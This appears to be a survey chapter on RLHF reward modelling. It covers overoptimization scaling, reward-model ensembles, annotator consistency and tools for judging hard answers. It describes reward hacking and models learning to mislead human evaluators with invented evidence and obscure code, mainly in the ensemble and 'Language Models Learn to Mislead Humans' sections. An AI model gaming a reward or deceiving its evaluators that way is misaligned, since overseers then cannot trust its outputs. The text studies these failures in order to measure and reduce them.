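### How far more comparisons raise the achievable gain

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more data helped. Using four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same data four times did not improve it. However, α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy, and Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for how they varied with data.

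Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

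$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof establishes one ceiling for the KL budget and another for the data, and the lower of the two applies.

The starting policy chooses answers without any information about their rewards, so the rewards of its answers follow the same bell curve. An inequality from information theory shows that a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Minimizing this bound over t gives the ceiling for the KL budget, σ√(2K). Best-of-n provides the intuition, because the best of n draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log n) above the average when n is large, and log n is roughly the KL divergence.

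The ceiling for the data depends on how many answers the developer has any information about. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so its expected value is the average. Even a policy with perfect knowledge of the labelled answers could do no better than choose the best relevant one or fall back on an average answer. Its expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1+2pM)), where the 1 accounts for the fallback.

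More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. If 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt, 10,000 comparisons provide about 200 relevant labelled answers, and the ceiling is 3.26σ. With 100,000 comparisons, about 2,000 are relevant and the ceiling is 3.90σ, only 20% higher. The next tenfold increase would raise it by another 14%.

Aouad and colleagues proved that, when both budgets are large, a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair of them. This holds even if the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, although the developer then needs more data.

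They tested the predicted relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. For every proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They also tried giving higher-scoring answers more weight, which approximates the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

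A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gain with noise-free labels, and 95–96% with Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. A straight line in M explained only 57% for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels. However, log M fitted the smallest proxy about as well as √(log M), so the experiments support slow growth more clearly than the exact formula.

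These fits test the shape of the curve but not its height, because a and b were free to take any value and p was never measured. Datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts. A developer who collected more labels on the same prompts might gain less. The relationship held even though the gold rewards did not exactly follow bell curves.

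### Setting the KL budget by the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to increase the KL budget in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In the example with p = 0.01, the two ceilings are equal at 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 7.6 nats for 100,000. In best-of-n sampling, these budgets correspond to about 550 and 5,400 samples, so ten times as much data justifies about ten times as many samples.

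The theorem shows that a larger budget cannot raise the ceiling, but it does not show that a larger budget does harm. The proof that the ceiling is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the labels. Optimizing that proxy harder would never reduce the expected gold reward. The evidence of harm comes from the measured curves, which were produced with ordinary fitted reward models as proxies.

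The advice is also hard to turn into an exact number. Developers don't know p, and a tenfold error in it shifts the budget by 2.3 nats. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so a budget worked out for best-of-n could stop reinforcement learning much too early.

A more practical approach is to have people judge a small policy's answers at several stages of training, find the KL divergence at which quality peaks, and stop the larger policy at the same KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the two policy sizes peaked at similar points, which suggests that this could work if the reward model and training method stay the same. The developer can enforce the limit by stopping early, since adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

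Developers can also refit the reward model to on-policy data during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k equal rounds would add βd·log k to the final gold reward, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They did not test the assumptions that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Because α does not change, the calculation still includes the ordinary loss from random error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies and evaluators updated together often converge on shared blind spots.

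### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If they make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score poorly with the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining an ensemble of this kind:

- the mean of the members' scores
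- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose one of five members is badly wrong about an answer and scores it 6, while the other four score it 1. All five give a second answer 1.5. The first answer ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 1. The second also ranks higher under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 4 reduces its score to 0. The lowest-score and variance rules are pessimistic: they give an answer less credit when its score is uncertain.

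Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in their main experiments, proxies with 44 million parameters. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same labels and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In another version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single reward model, or about 75% with noisy labels. Neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimization, but the ensemble mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated what remained without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2,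 which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are versions of a single formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain and imagine an adversary who shifts the odds towards low values but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting score is

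$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty in training, not the constant in the overoptimization curve. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean score, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

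This appears to save developers from choosing λ, but the result can be extreme. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, λ would be 25. An answer with scores of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 would receive −98, although no member scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the bell-curve version is too pessimistic when β is small. They also note that the variance in the formula must reflect real uncertainty, and that estimating it from five members gives a typical error of about 71%. Coste and colleagues had good results with much smaller values of λ. The theory clarifies the assumptions behind each rule, but Hahami and colleagues report no experiments showing that their default works better.

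Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less of both, in which the models share most of their parameters or the developer averages their parameters into a single model. Sharing parameters reduces memory and computation but could make the models' mistakes more alike.

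### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues, using reward models trained on real human labels for two of their three tasks. They ran the initial training on web text five times with different random seeds, then fitted each resulting model to the labels five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models from different initial training runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

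An ensemble of reward models trained separately from the start worked best. In best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, it beat the starting policy 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared their initial training won 87.3% of the time, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. How the members' scores were combined made little difference, though the mean was usually the best method or close to it.

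Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, lists appeared in about half of the policy's answers. Summaries doubled in length, although labelers had only slightly preferred longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can be good at detecting uncertainty about borderline cases but poor at detecting it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

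Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose each of J members has an error with the same variance, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The ensemble's mean is then only as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

members with independent errors. In their tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8.

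The true correlation between the members' errors may be lower than Afrin and Shihab measured. They estimated each member's error by comparing its score with another model's, and they proved that this method cannot distinguish random errors in the comparison model from errors shared by the whole ensemble.

Pessimistic scoring can't correct a shared error either. If every member overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the members' scores alone can distinguish these cases. This also limits any alarm based on disagreement. A developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as human judgments or a program that can check the answer.

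They used such a check to compare ways of combining the scores of five reward models on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Ranking answers by their mean score selected a correct answer for 12 problems, while ranking them by their lowest score or penalising uncertainty each did so for 13. Single reward models did slightly worse on average than the full ensemble. With only 44 problems where a correct answer was available, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules, but it gives no support to the idea that the two more pessimistic rules make up for mistakes the reward models share.

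### What a simulated labeler leaves out

The policies in these simulations were small, with up to 6 billion parameters in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 4 billion in Aouad and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

The gold model may also resemble the proxy more than a person would. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real labelers. The simulation doesn't count errors that the gold model and the proxy share, so it can make optimization look safer than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect. Their larger reward model, trained on the same labels as the ensembles, detected less reward hacking after reinforcement learning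 than a separate language model not trained on those labels. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different model families, which probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

A gold model is also much more consistent than people, who get tired and misread questions. It always gives the same answer the same score. Researchers can add noise by reversing labels at random, but this imitates human error poorly because people share biases, which don't average out over many labels as random mistakes do.

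The most important limitation of these simulations is that the gold reward is correct by definition, so they can't reveal elicitation error. An answer can't flatter a gold model, which has no opinions to confirm, but if the model learned from labelers who preferred flattering answers, the simulation may count sycophancy as an improvement in true quality.

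## Studies of annotators: do labels record stable preferences?

To find elicitation error, researchers have to study the people who supply the labels. The usual measure is how often two people choose the same answer. The contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed about 73% of the time. Few researchers have checked whether people agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

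### Agreement with others and with oneself

Two groups of labelers can show the same level of agreement for different reasons. In the first group, everyone leans towards answer A but chooses it only 80% of the time. Two people then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and one person who answers twice gives the same answer 68% of the time. In the second group, 80% of people always choose A and 20% always choose B. Two people picked at random still agree 68% of the time, but each person always gives the same answer when asked again. Extra labels help with the first group because they reveal a preference that everyone shares. The second group has two preferences, and pooling the labels hides one of them.

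The gap between the two measures therefore shows how much people really differ. If p is a person's chance of choosing the first answer in a pair, and people decide afresh each time, then

$$\text{self-agreement}-\text{agreement between people}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where the variance is across people. It is 0 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, which accounts for the second group's gap of 32 points.

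People should agree with themselves at least as often as with others on the same pairs, apart from sampling error, because the variance between people in how likely they are to prefer an answer can't be negative. The rates of 68% for self-agreement and 73% for agreement with others don't contradict this, because they come from different people judging different answers. OpenAI also chose its contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers. To separate people's inconsistency with themselves from their disagreement with others, a developer needs to measure both kinds of agreement on the same pairs.

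The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 75 comparisons. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and accounting for the fact that each person contributed several comparisons would widen that range. Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better", but this difference could easily be chance in a sample this small. Some participants may also have changed their answer to the option "about the same".

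A reward model's ranking accuracy can exceed either kind of agreement. In the first group, a model that always scored A higher would match 80% of the labels, although the labelers agree only 68% of the time. If two labelers agree 73% of the time, the best possible accuracy for a model that doesn't know who the labeler is lies between 73% and 84%. It is 84% if all pairs are equally difficult, and 73% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. InstructGPT's reward models reached about 72%, so their room for improvement could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than 10 percentage points.

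### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types, which differ in how much they reveal about a person's values.

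| Type of response | What lies behind the label | Main test | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask an equivalent question in different words | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
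| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as a misread scale or an unread answer | Swap the order of the answers, or include obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though not always a firm one | Check that it survives changes of time and wording and fits the person's related views | Train on it, and keep real disagreements |

The tests can miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. To detect this, researchers have to interview annotators or statistically compare how different groups respond to the same items.

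Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first test on PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people talked to language models and scored the answers out of 100. They found 136 cases in which someone entered nearly the same prompt twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The same prompt can produce a better or worse answer the second time, which would justify a different score. The answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model.

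Scores in these 44 cases differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. In a third case, an answer that only repeated the prompt received 47 and then 1.

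The classification depends heavily on the researchers' own view of what people could care about. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. As we would expect from that rule, all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk fell into this group. But PRISM showed several models' answers side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score next to a warmer one. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent scores, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are.

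The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer prompts. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30.

These differences matter most when they are in the same direction. For two requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, so a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to respond to the wording. In another pair, about finding security flaws in software, nearly as many people rated the two wordings very differently, but the averages were only 1 point apart, so the individual differences would largely cancel out in training. The two software prompts are also not quite equivalent, because only one specifies that the researcher will not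 exploit the flaws.

### Who a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap.

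To study majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped the verdict on 17 prompts (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

A more serious problem is that Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency without repeating questions. For each annotator, they calculated how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

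An annotator who rates every prompt about self-harm near 95 will look more consistent than one who gives low ratings to questions that might come from a worried parent and high ratings to requests for methods. The second annotator's ratings vary more within the theme, but they may reflect a clear standard about intent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average (r = −0.65). Part of this correlation could arise because people who consider a whole topic harmful tend to give high ratings that vary little. A filter based on this measure could therefore remove a legitimate view of harm along with careless labels.

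Removing inconsistent annotators would not obviously remove a demographic group. Age, race, education, income and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency. However, an analysis of 97 annotators could miss modest effects, and people with a minority opinion may not belong to a demographic minority. The same analysis suggests that removing people is the wrong remedy. Of the variation in the ratio that remained after accounting for these traits, only about 11% came from lasting differences between annotators. About half came from the theme, so revising the questions on difficult themes might achieve more.

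A filter based on true retests would avoid penalising people for distinguishing between prompts, but it could still remove thoughtful labelers who waver. Someone who weighs two close answers and chooses the first 55% of the time will repeat their choice 50.5% of the time, almost the same as someone tossing a coin. Pairs with a clear answer should separate the two, because the careful person will choose correctly and the coin-tosser will be right only half the time. Wavering is also useful information for the reward model, because it indicates that two answers deserve similar scores. If a developer keeps only the decisive labelers, the model may learn too large a gap between the scores of close answers.

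Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice someone makes in 75% of contexts is a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. They suggest giving inconsistent labels less weight as an alternative to discarding them, but say it is not yet known whether either approach produces better reward models.

### Biases that retests miss

Retests can't detect a bias that affects an annotator's judgment the same way every time, such as a consistent tendency to trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness. They found that assertiveness skewed annotators' judgments of factual errors, making confident answers seem more accurate than they were. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

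Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined existing preference data and found that labelers tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty. Tone may have misled them, but a hedged answer can also be less useful. A cleaner test would have people compare answers that make the same claims in different tones. Any bias toward a confident tone is likely to be worst when an answer is too hard to check, because the labeler then has little besides tone to judge by.

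A labeler's mood or stress could also affect many labels in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work under prolonged stress may come to prefer emotionally validating answers. Suppose rested labelers choose the more validating of two answers 50% of the time and distressed labelers choose it 60% of the time. If distressed people supply 40% of the labels, the validating answer will win 54% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will make the estimate more precise, but it will still center on 54% rather than 50%.

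This would happen even if the labelers worked independently. If their states also change together, for example because a vendor gives everyone a distressing batch in the same week, their labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels. Checking agreement between labelers would not reveal the problem, because people under the same strain might agree with each other.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data showing that the effect exists. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and much less from ranking ordinary answers. They propose measuring the style of publicly available models, but a validating style could have many causes. A more direct test would first show distressing material to a randomly chosen group of labelers, then have all labelers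 judge the same pairs.

The form of the question can also change the label. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, psychologists have known since 1971 that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher value when they rate the two separately. A developer who converts separate scores into pairwise preferences may therefore get different labels from one who asks for direct comparisons.

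Labels can also be unreliable when annotators must choose between answers they consider equally good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants called the two answers "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18%. If a form without this option had led them to choose at random, even a perfect reward model would have predicted only half of those labels, and its measured accuracy would have fallen by 9 points. Training on such labels may do less harm than this suggests, because random choices between equal answers will roughly balance out over many pairs. But the choices can become biased if undecided people tend to pick the answer on the left.

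### Lasting differences between people

Some disagreement remains even when people answer carefully. In a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth, 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera, the legal category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups, and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race or religion. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Pooling labels on such a question would hide these differences and make people look nearly indifferent.

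Developers can learn about such differences only if they record who supplied each label. PRISM links the scores given by 1,500 people from 75 countries to a survey of their backgrounds and views. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. In a related study of 15,000 people, human preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models.

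That finding points to a problem that recruiting a more varied group of labelers can't fix. If every answer on offer expresses similar values, people who hold other values have no way to show it. Community Alignment therefore prompted models to write deliberately different answers to the same question, and showed that this helped training methods learn varied preferences.

Comparisons also can't record that someone finds both answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not.

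For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that a method that selects a single winner discards answers with broad support. But people accepted 65% of all the answers. If each person had accepted each answer with that probability, regardless of its content, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-accepted answers. The main result is therefore what one would expect by chance at that acceptance rate.

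The study also exaggerates how much reward modelling discards. Chua and colleagues count every answer except the winner as lost, but a reward model scores every answer. If two answers are about equally acceptable, their scores can be close, and a policy trained with a KL penalty may still produce both. A single score does omit why people support an answer, so the written justifications that Chua and colleagues collected are more informative on this point. Some show people accepting different answers for coherent local or practical reasons.

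### Collecting labels that can be checked

Most of these problems are easier to detect during collection than afterwards, when the developer may have only one label per pair and no record of who supplied it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several inexpensive additions to an ordinary labelling task. The evidence that each addition reveals a problem is stronger than the evidence that it improves the model.

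| Addition | How to use it | Evidence that it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Repeat 5–8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session | Ten people repeated 68% of their choices after three days |
| Order swaps | Reverse the two answers when a pair appears again | Psychologists have found order effects in other judgments, but their size in preference labels is uncertain |
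| Reworded questions | Write equivalent versions of 10–15% of items | Wording moved the average harm rating by 15 points in one PluriHarms pair and hardly at all in two others |
| A "no preference" option | Allow ties, and look for items that attract many of them | People used the option in 18% of judgments when it was available |
| Recorded identity | Keep an anonymous identifier, relevant background, and the time and order of each person's tasks | PRISM and Community Alignment record lasting differences; there is no direct evidence yet on stress |

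The additions work better in combination. An annotator who always clicks the left answer will pass every repeated item if the order stays the same, and fail every one if it is reversed. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer will pass both checks.

Researchers can also use repeated items to assess individual annotators. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this method, called self-consistency monitoring, with having an expert review a sample of each person's labels. An expert may disagree with a careful annotator because the answers are close in quality. For three of four preference datasets, they calculated that an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per person to tell careful annotators from careless ones, even under ideal conditions.

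In their model, an annotator pays attention to a share η of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. Even careful judgments behave like coin tosses a share δ of the time. The chance that the person gives the same label twice is then

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Liu and colleagues assume that δ is small, and so treat low self-agreement as a sign of carelessness. The retest result of 68% casts doubt on that assumption. It implies η(1−δ) = 0.36, so a manager who took δ to be 0.1 would conclude that annotators had paid attention to only 40% of the items. But annotators could also produce this result by paying full attention and finding many of the choices close. Developers should therefore set the passing mark using repeated pairs with a clear answer, or compare annotators who judged the same items.

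They also need enough repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 per person, but with 20 repeats, a measured rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 20 points. Twenty repeats are enough to identify some people who are guessing, but not to rank the others. With 100 repeats, the margin falls to about 9 points. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five people label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% of the items would provide 100 repeats per person and add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

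Golden questions, which have a known answer, can distinguish a careful annotator who wavers on close pairs from one who isn't reading. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have a clear answer and look like the ordinary items. To find such questions, they used a reward model to select the pairs with the most predictable preferences. In most of the six datasets, the model's predictions matched the human label on more than 90% of the most predictable tenth of pairs.

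They then tried the questions on 90 people recruited online. Annotators who answered all the golden questions correctly were more accurate on the other items than those who missed any. This gap was larger than the gap between those who passed and those who failed a common attention check that tells people which option to select, probably because careless annotators can easily spot such instructions.

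This is good evidence that golden questions help to identify careless work, but the method could also penalise careful annotators who disagree with the dataset's existing labels, because accuracy here means matching those labels. A reward model that selects the questions may also favour pairs in which the longer or more confident answer won. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts review the selection. It would also be sensible to check that people from different backgrounds find the answers equally clear, and to use at least a few dozen questions so that annotators can't learn to recognise them.

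A developer can base pay on either kind of check. In their work on self-consistency monitoring, Liu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They asked how far each falls short of the result the developer could achieve by observing effort directly. For large numbers of checked items, n, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the fixed bonus and 1/n with steadily rising pay. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would therefore reduce the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with rising pay. The shortfall shrinks more slowly with the bonus because people have little incentive to do better than they need to pass, and more accurate monitoring lets them aim closer to the threshold.

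These results assume that annotators are risk-averse and understand how their effort affects their pay. The online experiment compared types of golden question, not payment schemes, so it doesn't show that either contract improves labels. Annotators may also learn to satisfy the check used to set their pay. Paying for self-consistency rewards anyone who follows a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer, and paying for agreement with other labelers penalises honest minorities. Clear golden questions are a safer basis for a bonus, as long as the developer doesn't use them to judge answers to contested questions.

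## Experiments on helping people judge difficult answers

A labeler can prefer correct answers and still be unable to tell which answer is correct. Repeated questions and extra labelers won't expose the problem if a mistake is convincing enough, and golden questions miss it because their answers are clear. To study it, researchers take tasks with known answers, hide those answers from the judges, and count how many wrong answers the judges accept.

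### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this problem worse. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve algorithmic problems.

For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on users' comparisons of answers from different models on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this reward to imitate people, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

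The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
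|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although hardly more of them were correct. In the first setting, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the remaining wrong answers misled people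 far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have found the correct answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. For the programming tasks, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

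Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in their reproduction of the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

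The human results still show that training can make wrong answers much harder to detect. But in that training, the model often could not produce a correct answer, and the question-answering reward models could not check whether answers were correct. The results are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. They may be more relevant to tasks so hard that nobody can check the answer.

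### Critiques written by a model

Finding an error is often harder than confirming one someone else has pointed out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. Judging critiques can be as difficult as judging the code, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, knowing what a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

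CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on a review. On programs with natural errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, a labeler had already noticed these natural errors, so the test left out the errors that people most need help with.

CriticGPT's critiques also included bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques listed more real bugs and more imaginary ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited a CriticGPT critique covered more problems than contractors working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, though more than unassisted contractors.

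In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second labeler gave flawless answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of assistance, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were likely to be worse than average. Some contractors may also have accepted reports of problems that didn't exist. A cleaner test would take the criticised answers and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers.

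*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques with much stronger models, but used weaker models as judges instead of people. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version that had no critic.

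The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised this score by 14 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, and by 16 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged those of Opus 4.6. With one pair of Qwen models, the gain was 7 or 14 points, depending on the prompt. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

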